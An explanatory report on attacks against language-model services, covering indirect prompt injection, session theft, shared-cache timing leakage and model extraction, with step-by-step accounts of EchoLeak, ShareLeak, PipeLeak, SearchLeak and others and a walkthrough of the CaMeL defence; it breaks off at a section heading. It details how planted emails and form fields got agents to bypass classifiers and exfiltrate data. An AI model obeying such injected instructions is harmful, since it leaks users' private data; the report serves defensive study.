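# Prompt injection, session compromise, shared-cache leakage and model extraction: four kinds of attack on services built on language models

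## How a language-model service handles a request, and what each attack targets

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people who use such a model do not run it themselves. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send text to the model and receive text back. Developers use the API to build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants. A question typed into one of these products may pass through several companies' computers before an answer comes back.

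Attackers have found ways to attack several points along that path. They can plant instructions in text that the model will read, steal the secret that keeps a user logged in, or infer another customer's prompt from a shared cache. They can also query a model repeatedly to extract its weights (the numbers it learned in training), copy its abilities or recover passages of its training text. These attacks require different kinds of access and harm different people.

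Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant, which can read her email, what the suppliers wrote over the weekend. The assistant has no model of its own, so it uses one through an API relay, an intermediary that forwards requests from many customers to model providers. Every part of this example exists in commercial services.

### Login and the session credential

The employee logs in with a password and a code from her phone. The server then issues a session credential, a random secret that her browser usually keeps as a cookie and sends with each later request. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, explains that sessions exist because people would look for workarounds if they had to enter both the password and the code at every click. NIST requires the secret to be at least 64 bits long and to expire.

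Nobody can guess such a secret in practice, but malware can copy it, and an ordinary cookie works for whoever presents it. An infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys from a computer, can therefore steal a session after the employee has passed both login checks, and the phone code gives no further protection. A newer design, the device-bound session credential, makes the browser prove cryptographically that it holds the secret. The browser can keep that secret in protected storage, which is harder for malware to reach.

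What a thief gains from a stolen session depends on the assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can use only the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open. This limit keeps one employee out of another's files, but it doesn't stop a thief who holds the session, because the server treats the thief as the signed-in user, with that user's permissions and prompt history. Administrators can add conditions, such as requiring the device to meet company rules, which may stop a copied cookie from working elsewhere.

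### Assembling the context

The model has no access to the employee's mailbox, so the assistant has to supply the relevant emails along with her question. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot searches the user's data and adds what it finds to the prompt before sending it to the model. All the text the model gets for one answer is its context. According to OpenAI's prompt caching guide for developers, the context starts with a hidden message from OpenAI, followed by definitions of the tools the model may call, the developer's instructions, and the conversation, including the results of tool calls. The suppliers' emails would be in the conversation. If the model calls for an attachment, the assistant fetches it, appends the text and sends the whole context again. One question can therefore lead to several requests to the model, each starting with the same long text as the one before.

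Indirect prompt injection is possible because outsiders wrote some of the text the model reads. An attacker hides instructions in content such as an email or web page, and the model follows them when it reads that content for someone else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which developers can fix by passing user input separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as an instruction. David C doubts that language models will ever have as complete a fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates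 instructions from data.

The danger arises because the assistant can open the employee's mailbox and the supplier cannot. A supplier whose email steers the assistant can therefore use the assistant's access. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with an email of this kind.

### The relay and the serving engine

The assistant sends the context to the relay with the company's relay key. The relay checks the key, meters usage, translates the request into the provider's format and pays the provider's bill. It then forwards the request, often under a credential of its own that serves many customers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the provider's cache may then be unable to tell those customers apart.

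The request reaches the provider's serving engine, software that runs requests from many tenants (customers sharing the system) on the same processors. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) divides the engine's work into two stages. During prefill, the engine processes all the tokens of the context in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one by one.

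Both stages depend on attention, the operation by which a transformer (the design behind these models) relates each token to the ones before it. In every layer of the model, the token at position $i$ gets three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to and including position $i$, and averages their values, giving more weight to the keys that match better:

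$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. Each query is used only once, at its own position, but every later token needs the keys and values again. The engine stores them in the KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole context for each token of the answer. Prefill fills the cache for the whole prompt, and each decoding step then appends the latest token's key and value (*DropKV*, 2026).

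### Why only an identical prefix will do

From the second layer on, a stored entry depends on earlier tokens as well as its own. In the first layer, the key and value depend only on the token and its position. But the output $o_i$ mixes in the values of all earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from that output. The second-layer entry for "bank" is therefore different after "river" than after "savings", and the same is true in later layers.

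Later tokens have no such effect, because the sum stops at position $i$. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this by induction. Appended text leaves the earlier entries in the first layer unchanged, and if it leaves them unchanged in one layer, it also leaves them unchanged in the next. An entry therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

If two requests share their first 2,000 tokens and differ in the next one, the engine can reuse the 2,000 stored entries for the second request. It must compute everything after them, even if the rest of the text is identical. This reuse across requests is called prefix caching, and it is exact only when the prefix is identical. Storing the entries for a popular document and inserting them wherever it appears is not exact. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) explains that if the engine processes two fragments separately, the entries for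 the second don't take the first into account. *KV-LTM* (2026) lists several systems that reuse fragments anyway, one of them after recomputing some of the entries, but their results can differ from those of a full computation.

*Automatic Prefix Caching*, a page in the documentation of the popular open-source engine vLLM, shows how the matching works. The engine cuts the context into blocks and labels each full block with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the hash of the block before it. If two blocks have the same hash, their contexts are therefore identical from the first token through the end of that block. In the documentation's example, a block holds four tokens, and a new prompt of 14 tokens shares its first ten with an earlier prompt. The engine reuses the cached results for the first eight tokens but computes the whole third block again, because only two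 of its four tokens match.

Providers have a strong reason to cache prompt prefixes. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that caching can cut time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, by up to 80%. It also reduces the cost of repeated input. On most of OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, storing a prefix of at least 1,024 tokens for at least 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price. Using the same prefix in ten requests then costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times.

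The customer can also observe the time saved. Time to first token consists mostly of queueing and prefill, so an unusually fast reply suggests that the engine has recently processed the same prompt beginning, perhaps for another customer. Yan and Zhang describe an attacker who has no access to the server and is an ordinary API customer who opens accounts, sends chosen prompts and times the replies. The attacker starts with a known or guessed beginning of another tenant's prompt, tries different continuations, keeps the one that brings a fast reply, and repeats the process from there.

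The prefix rule makes this practical. Where the engine matches token by token, the attacker can confirm a secret one token at a time. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a secret of $L$ tokens then takes at most $V\times L$ attempts if the timing is clear. If the cache matched only whole prompts, the attacker would have to guess the entire secret at once, which could take $V^L$ attempts.

Separating the tenants closes this channel but gives up the savings from sharing between them. In vLLM, a request can carry a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. Each later block's hash depends on the previous one, so requests with different salts never match at any block. OpenAI states that organisations do not share prompt caches. This separates relays from one another but not, by itself, the customers behind each relay. In its guide, OpenAI also advises developers to give each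 customer a separate cache key, citing probing for cache hits as one reason.

### The answer, and the four families of attack

The relay passes the answer back to the assistant, which shows it to the employee or acts on it. Anyone else with an API account can query the same model and keep the replies, and query-based attacks need little more than this access.

| Family | Attacker | Point of entry | What the victim loses |
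|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Author of an email, web page or file | Content that the assistant adds to the context | Control of the assistant, and data within its reach |
| Session compromise | Whoever holds a user's session credential | The check that a user is logged in | The user's chats, files and permissions |
| Shared-cache leakage | Another tenant of the same service | Response times or reported cache hits | The text of a customer's prompt |
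| Querying for weights | API customer | Queries, usually with token probabilities in the reply | The provider's model parameters |
| Querying for abilities | API customer | Queries with text replies | The provider's lead over a copy trained on its answers |
| Querying for training text | API customer | Queries with text replies | Text that may belong to authors or private persons |

The attacks in the last three rows share an attacker and an entry point, but NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, does not treat them as one attack. It defines model extraction as obtaining information about a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries, and lists the extraction of training data separately. The distinction matters when choosing a defense. Differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any single training record can influence a model's output,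 protects the training data but, as NIST notes, gives no guarantee against extraction of the model.

Stealing a model's weights also requires different access from imitating its abilities. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, reports that the known attacks on weights rely on log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Providers have since restricted access to these scores. Imitation needs only the text of the answers, which a provider cannot withhold from its customers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a common technique that becomes an attack when the provider has not allowed it. Memorisation extraction means getting a model to reproduce its training text, and it may harm people who have never dealt with the provider.

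### Trust boundaries, and where the research has gone

Zhou and colleagues describe a hosted model in terms of five trust boundaries, the lines between parties who have no reason to trust each other. One lies between the client and the interface. Everything an outside caller learns passes through it, and all three attacks that query the model cross it. Another lies between tenants in the serving engine, where one customer's requests can change how fast another's run. Shared-cache leakage crosses this second boundary.

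The context holds text at three levels of privilege: the developer's instructions at the top, the user's input below them, and third-party content such as retrieved emails at the bottom. In indirect prompt injection, the model follows instructions in third-party content as if they came from the user. A database checks permissions and a serving engine can compare salts, but current models have no comparable way to enforce the boundaries between these levels, because all three kinds of text are tokens in one sequence. Developers can still impose the boundaries from outside the model by restricting what the assistant may do once it has read untrusted text.

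The survey's scheme largely leaves out theft of a user's login. Its six classes of adversary are users who only send queries, users who fine-tune a model, authors of injected content, observers of side channels such as timing, dishonest providers or intermediaries, and attackers in the supply chain. None of them holds someone else's session credential. The interface authenticates callers, but a stolen credential passes that check. The survey also excludes general cloud security unrelated to model serving, which is reasonable for a survey of research on models, but a company that planned its defences from the survey alone would overlook the theft of employees' session cookies.

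Research effort is uneven across security goals. Of the 120 studies from 2020 to 2026 that the survey codes, 53 (44.2%) concern behavioural integrity, meaning whether a model follows its provider's policy and gives developers priority over users. Another goal, the confidentiality of user and training data, accounts for 38.3%, and the confidentiality of models and applications for 20.8%; one study can count under several goals. Behavioural integrity's share of the whole field is probably higher, because Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies from that literature and aimed for full coverage elsewhere. The 44.2% includes work on jailbreaks, in which users themselves persuade a model to break its rules, so it is not the share of work on injected emails.

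The survey found only four attack or measurement studies on side channels, three about shared caches and one about packet lengths in encrypted traffic, and only one defence. Its search ended in June 2026, too early to include *KeyPooling* and *Mirage*, so the gap has since narrowed slightly. Another survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), groups the literature on AI agents by boundary and also finds it uneven. Work on combinations is sparser still. Only seven of the 120 studies span more than one layer of the service, although Zhou and colleagues outline a single application that can be compromised by attacks across four boundaries.

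## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a stranger's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's private data to the stranger's server. They named the attack EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft and published it on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

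*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed it from public material in *EchoLeak*, but they ran no experiments, so their paper is not an independent confirmation.

### Getting the email into the context

The attacker has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal SharePoint sites. The email has no effect until she asks a question to which it seems relevant. Copilot then adds the email to its context, along with any private documents the search has found.

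EchoLeak is a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she does have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Copilot scans emails in the background, which would mean the attack could work without her using Copilot. In Ravia's account, however, Copilot retrieves the email only in response to a question.

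The attacker therefore wants the email to match as many questions as possible. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search works inside, and assumed for simplicity that it compares embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common measure of how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

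$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a question's embedding and an email's embedding is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. If an email has a single embedding, the search system retrieves it only for questions whose embeddings are close to that one. A long email can match a wider range of questions, because the system splits it into chunks and gives each chunk its own embedding.

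The researchers first considered repeating one message with a few characters changed each time. A language model can still understand the altered text, but its embedding may change a lot. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But to spread the copies' embeddings well, an attacker would have to know which embedding model Copilot uses, and Microsoft has not published that. The researchers instead wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put their instructions in each section. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate.

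### From the context to the attacker's server

Microsoft runs a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reach the model. The researchers got past it by making their instructions look like ordinary business correspondence. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of realistic examples to train such classifiers on. More examples would probably help only up to a point, because many legitimate emails also ask the reader to gather information and pass it on.

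The model then followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its context and writing it into a web address on the attacker's server. A web server can log every address a browser requests from it, so the attacker only needed the employee's browser to request this one.

Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language. The researchers first used this gap for an attack that still required the employee to click a link. They then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically.

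The last barrier was the Copilot page's content security policy, which limits the domains the browser may load images from. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed many of Microsoft's own domains. The researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and then one in Teams, which required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image from Teams, which requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the private data.

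The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. Reddy and Gujral point out that the employee would have noticed at most a broken link or image. According to Ravia, anything in the context could leak this way, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

### Which faults were old and which was new

| Step | Safeguard | Why the safeguard failed | Kind of fault |
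|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email enters the context | Injection classifier | The email resembled normal correspondence | Specific to language models |
| The model follows the email and selects private data | None that the model reliably enforces | The model does not separate instructions from data | Specific to language models |
| The answer contains an outside address | Link filter | The filter recognised only some notations | Ordinary web fault |
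| The browser sends the address out | Content security policy | The policy allowed a service that fetches outside addresses | Ordinary web fault |

Web developers have long known about the kinds of faults in the last two rows. Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams step as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Developers can fix such faults by extending the filter to every notation or by removing the service from the list of permitted domains.

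The fault in the second row has no such fix. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges even when someone with fewer privileges starts it.

Ravia wants this narrower term because "prompt injection" is too broad to guide a defence. An email that asks for information may be harmless, but an outside email that refers to data beyond itself is suspicious, and a guardrail could check for such references. Aim developed guardrails of this kind for its customers, so it had a commercial interest in the idea. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that a lasting fix would require either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly.

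Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences and predict which of them would stop the final leak. They expect four to work: lists of permitted addresses, a stricter content security policy, a proxy that loads only signed image addresses, and human approval. They expect the leak to still happen despite labels on outside text, a default of answering only from internal sources, checks on the format of the answer, or monitoring of outgoing data. These are predictions, although the paper at one point refers to "our tests".

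One of the predictions also contradicts Reddy and Gujral's claim elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. That claim seems right, since the model cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

Such a rule would also block some legitimate requests. The employee in the earlier example wanted to know what her suppliers had written, and Copilot cannot tell her without reading their emails. Reddy and Gujral would let Copilot use outside messages when she explicitly asks for them, but keep internal files out of the same answer. This would protect the files, but a supplier might still be able to use an email to steal another supplier's prices, because both suppliers' emails come from outside.

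### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone lost data

Microsoft made its changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that the flaw is fully mitigated and that it published the entry for transparency. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Both changes reduce the opportunities for an attack, but neither makes the model better at telling instructions from data.

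The work took about five months, which Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. Gruss told Goldman that part of the delay came from finding the right teams within Microsoft and explaining a new type of flaw to them.

There is no known victim. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customer, and its advisory marks the flaw as not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Outsiders have few ways to check this, since employees were unlikely to report a theft they couldn't see. Microsoft was better placed to look for one because the final version of the attack sent the data through its Teams service.

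### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that had already worked against a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that it was new, saying that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious content or could steal only very limited data.

Willison attributes all these attacks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Any system that has all three is open to this kind of theft. In principle, a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. After EchoLeak, researchers reported the same combination in several other products, some of which made it much easier for an attacker to get the data out.

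Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* had already shown that an attacker could steal data from a Copilot Studio agent, and Zenity warned that any untrusted source connected to an agent can carry an injection. In November 2025 another company, Capsule Security, found a flaw that it named ShareLeak. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attacker typed instructions into the comment field of a form, and the agent joined the comment to its own system instructions. The agent then took customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker.

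The agent that ShareLeak targeted already had permission to send email, so the attack needed no hidden image or gap in a browser policy. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. Its public record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a week later as CVE-2026-21520. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the severity as 7.5.

VentureBeat's article *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) does not describe any successful attack after the patch, although its headline gives the impression that the patch failed. The news site Claw Times also wrote that the patch did not fully prevent the leak. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the agent sent the data anyway. A separate filter against data loss did not react because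 it treated the Outlook email as an authorised operation.

### Salesforce and the choice of exits

Capsule found a similar flaw, PipeLeak, in Agentforce, the agent platform of the business-software company Salesforce. The attacker writes instructions into a public form for sales enquiries, known as leads. When an employee later asks the agent to review the lead, the agent follows the instructions and emails other customers' records to the attacker. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the tests reached no limit on the number of records sent.

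Salesforce had repaired a similar flaw months earlier. In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, which also began with a lead form but sent the data out in an image address, as EchoLeak did. Willison explains that Salesforce's content security policy still allowed an expired domain, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the policy and told the magazine that published *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* that its patches kept agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. PipeLeak got around this repair by using email.

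Salesforce at first called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Paz objected that an agent that needs approval for every operation is not really an agent. According to Claw Times, Salesforce later said that it had fixed the specific scenario and turned on human confirmation by default for actions involving email. This partly answers Paz's objection, since the agent can still read and summarise leads without interruption, but the protection now depends on whether the person confirming the email notices what is wrong with it.

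Attackers can also extract data through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) reported in September on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records this way. When a computer looks up a name under the attacker's domain, it can end up sending that name to a server the attacker runs. Data written into the name then reaches the attacker even if no web page loads and no email is sent.

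Salesforce did not assign PipeLeak a CVE number when Capsule disclosed it. Microsoft did assign one to ShareLeak, a decision Capsule called "highly unusual" for an agent-building platform. Customers' security teams use these numbers to track which flaws affect them. Differences between two vendors' CVE records may therefore reflect their reporting policies more than the safety of their agents.

### SearchLeak: instructions in a link

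In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack took one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contained a search query, which Copilot's enterprise search treated as a prompt and ran as soon as the page opened. The query contained instructions to find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

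Copilot had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but applied it only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search used its own servers to fetch the attacker's address. Bing had the same role as Teams in EchoLeak. Varonis describes the timing fault and the Bing fault as classic web bugs, which the attacker could exploit here only because the injected prompt put an image into the answer.

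The attack stole the title of an email in the demonstration. A title alone can be valuable, because titles often contain one-time login codes. Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so it could also have found calendar entries and internal documents.

SearchLeak fits the trifecta, but its instructions arrived as the employee's own query, with her level of privilege, rather than in a document the model had retrieved. Even a model that ignored all instructions in third-party text would probably have followed them. The search page is a better place for a defence, since it could show the query and wait for the employee to submit it.

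Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical, as The Next Web reported, and fixed it on its own side. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration, with no reports of active exploitation. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries planted in Copilot's persistent memory. Microsoft patched that too, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

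| Attack | Source of the instructions | Data within reach | Way out | What the victim does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Copilot's context | Image address, through Teams | Asks Copilot a question |
| ForcedLeak | Public lead form | Sales leads | Image address, on an expired domain | Asks about the lead |
| ShareLeak | Form comment | Customer data in SharePoint | Outlook email | Nothing, if the form starts the agent |
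| PipeLeak | Public lead form | Customer records | Email | Asks the agent to review the lead |
| SearchLeak | Search query in a link | Emails, calendar and files | Image address, through Bing | Clicks the link |

Vendors have mostly tried to block the routes through which data can leak, because an agent that processes enquiries has to read what strangers write, and an office assistant is of little use without access to the office's files. But each new tool may add another route, and the vendor has to find them all. Designs such as CaMeL instead restrict what an agent may do with untrusted data.

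On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click chains that use emails to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work comes from Cato AI Labs, the successor to the Aim team that discovered EchoLeak.

### What attackers are known to have done

Security companies found and demonstrated all the attacks in the table, and several of them sell protection against such attacks. Their work shows that the attacks were possible, but not how often criminals use them. News coverage and incident databases sometimes present this kind of research as if it were real crime. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported on ReLeak under a headline that called it a "campaign" to steal victims' data, although it was Cato's own research. The OECD's entry on ShareLeak and PipeLeak, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft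 and Salesforce* (2026), has a title that suggests real thefts, but its AI-generated summary describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered.

The lack of known victims also does not prove that nobody used the flaws. VentureBeat advised companies with affected Copilot Studio agents to look for signs of an attack between 24 November 2025, when Capsule found ShareLeak, and the patch on 15 January. That period may be too short, because an attacker could have found the flaw before Capsule did.

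The evidence of prompt injection in ordinary commerce is firmer. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries used to bias the recommendations of AI assistants. In an example invented by Microsoft, a finance chief asks an assistant to research cloud suppliers and receives a strong recommendation for one of them, without knowing that someone has manipulated the assistant. Freely available tools make the technique easy to use.

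Microsoft counted prompts and companies, but not the users whom the prompts misled. Some of the attempts may have failed, since Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. But a company that wants a better recommendation only has to get its text into the model's context. It doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out, because the harm lies in the answer that the user reads. Blocking the routes that EchoLeak and its successors used to send data out would therefore not stop this kind of attack.

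## CaMeL: limiting what injected instructions can do

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes reach a language model and that the model will sometimes obey it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes their system, which puts ordinary software between the model and its tools. That software decides what the assistant may do with anything it has read. CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label that stays attached to a piece of data.

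*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces part of the design to the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools. The DeepMind researchers kept this division and closed a gap that Willison had missed.

### One request, step by step

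Suppose the employee tells her assistant to "send Bob the file he asked for". Bob's last message asks for the current price list. He has pasted a customer's note below his request, and the note contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the company's contracts to an outside address. An ordinary assistant would put all of this into one context and rely on the model to ignore the instruction in the note.

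In CaMeL, a privileged model receives her request and descriptions of the available tools, but not Bob's message. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a programming language that current models write well. For this request the plan might be:

```
message = get_last_message(sender="Bob")
name    = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does Bob want?", message)
file    = find_file(name)
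send_email(recipient=contact_address("Bob"), attachment=file)
```

The plan is complete before any model reads Bob's message, and it fixes which tools can run and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Text that a tool returns can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a step. This plan has no step that sends contracts, so the hostile line cannot cause any to be sent.

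An interpreter then runs the program. It fetches Bob's message and passes it to the quarantined model, which may well follow the hostile line. But this model cannot call tools. It can only return a value, and the program can require a particular type of value, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the value under `name`, and the privileged model never reads it.

The interpreter also keeps track of where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that CaMeL's labels record a value's sources and the people who may read it. Values inherit these labels, so `name` is as untrusted as the message it came from. In their own extension of CaMeL, Nikolaou and colleagues rank origins from most to least trusted, and a value computed from several others gets the least trusted rank among them:

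$$\ell\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big)=\max_i\,\ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the rank of $x$, and a higher rank means less trust.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A company might let `send_email` run only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. Bob's address comes from the employee's own contacts, and he is allowed to read the price list, so the email goes out.

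### What the labels stop and what they let through

An attacker can also corrupt the data that the plan uses without changing the plan. In the DeepMind researchers' example, the user says that Bob's address is in the notes of a meeting, so the plan has to use the quarantined model to extract it. A hostile line in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as written and send the document to the attacker. The dual-LLM pattern did not prevent this. In CaMeL, the address carries the label of the notes, so the policy can reject it or have the assistant ask the user for approval.

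If the hostile line in Bob's message makes the quarantined model name the salary list instead of the price list, the interpreter finds the file but refuses to send it to Bob, because the file's label does not list him as a permitted reader.

Now suppose the line causes the model to name last year's price list, which Bob is allowed to read. Every check passes, and Bob gets the wrong prices. CaMeL controls which actions the assistant takes and where information goes, but it cannot check whether the information is true. Similarly, hidden text in a supplier's email may dictate the summary an employee asks for. CaMeL therefore gives little protection against biased recommendations like the ones Microsoft found.

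The policies also have to cover every route by which data can leave the system. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in the assistant's answer, which a policy that covers only tool calls would miss. When Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, they extended its policies to the final answer to address this kind of leak.

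### Results on AgentDojo, and the price

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on simulated workplace tasks involving email, a cloud drive, Slack messages, banking and travel planning, with attacks placed in some of the data. The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

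The benchmark is now too easy to show much about a defence. Choi and colleagues ran its 935 attacks against GPT-5.2 with no added protection, and only 0.2% succeeded. CaMeL's main advantage over such a model is that its protection against new steps does not depend on how the attacker words the text.

That protection covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator assigned their tasks. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address as well. The plans of the orchestrator and the database agent did not change. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted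 and added the extra email to its plan.

To fix this, the researchers pass instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The researchers used no data policies, so these figures measure only the protection of the plan. An attacker who knows about the gap would also succeed more often than the 0.2% average suggests.

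CaMeL fails when untrusted text has to determine the steps of a task. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to do whatever an email asks. The privileged model cannot plan this because it must not read the email. The quarantined model can read the email but may lack the context about the user's purpose needed to pick out the right information. Letting it send questions to the privileged model would open a new path for injected text.

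Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will approve everything if the assistant asks too often. Willison points out that even careful people make mistakes. The security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email weeks earlier, while jet-lagged.

Some rules do not fit CaMeL's policies at all, because a policy looks at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL finds out only when it reaches the last action, after it has spent time and money on everything before it. Their system instead checks the whole plan before any tool runs. One of its rules reads

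$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient\_tainted}\lor\text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

which means that on every path through the plan, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. The choice of Python causes another difficulty. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as errors that change the course of a program make it hard to prove where information can flow.

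### Training the model or filtering its input

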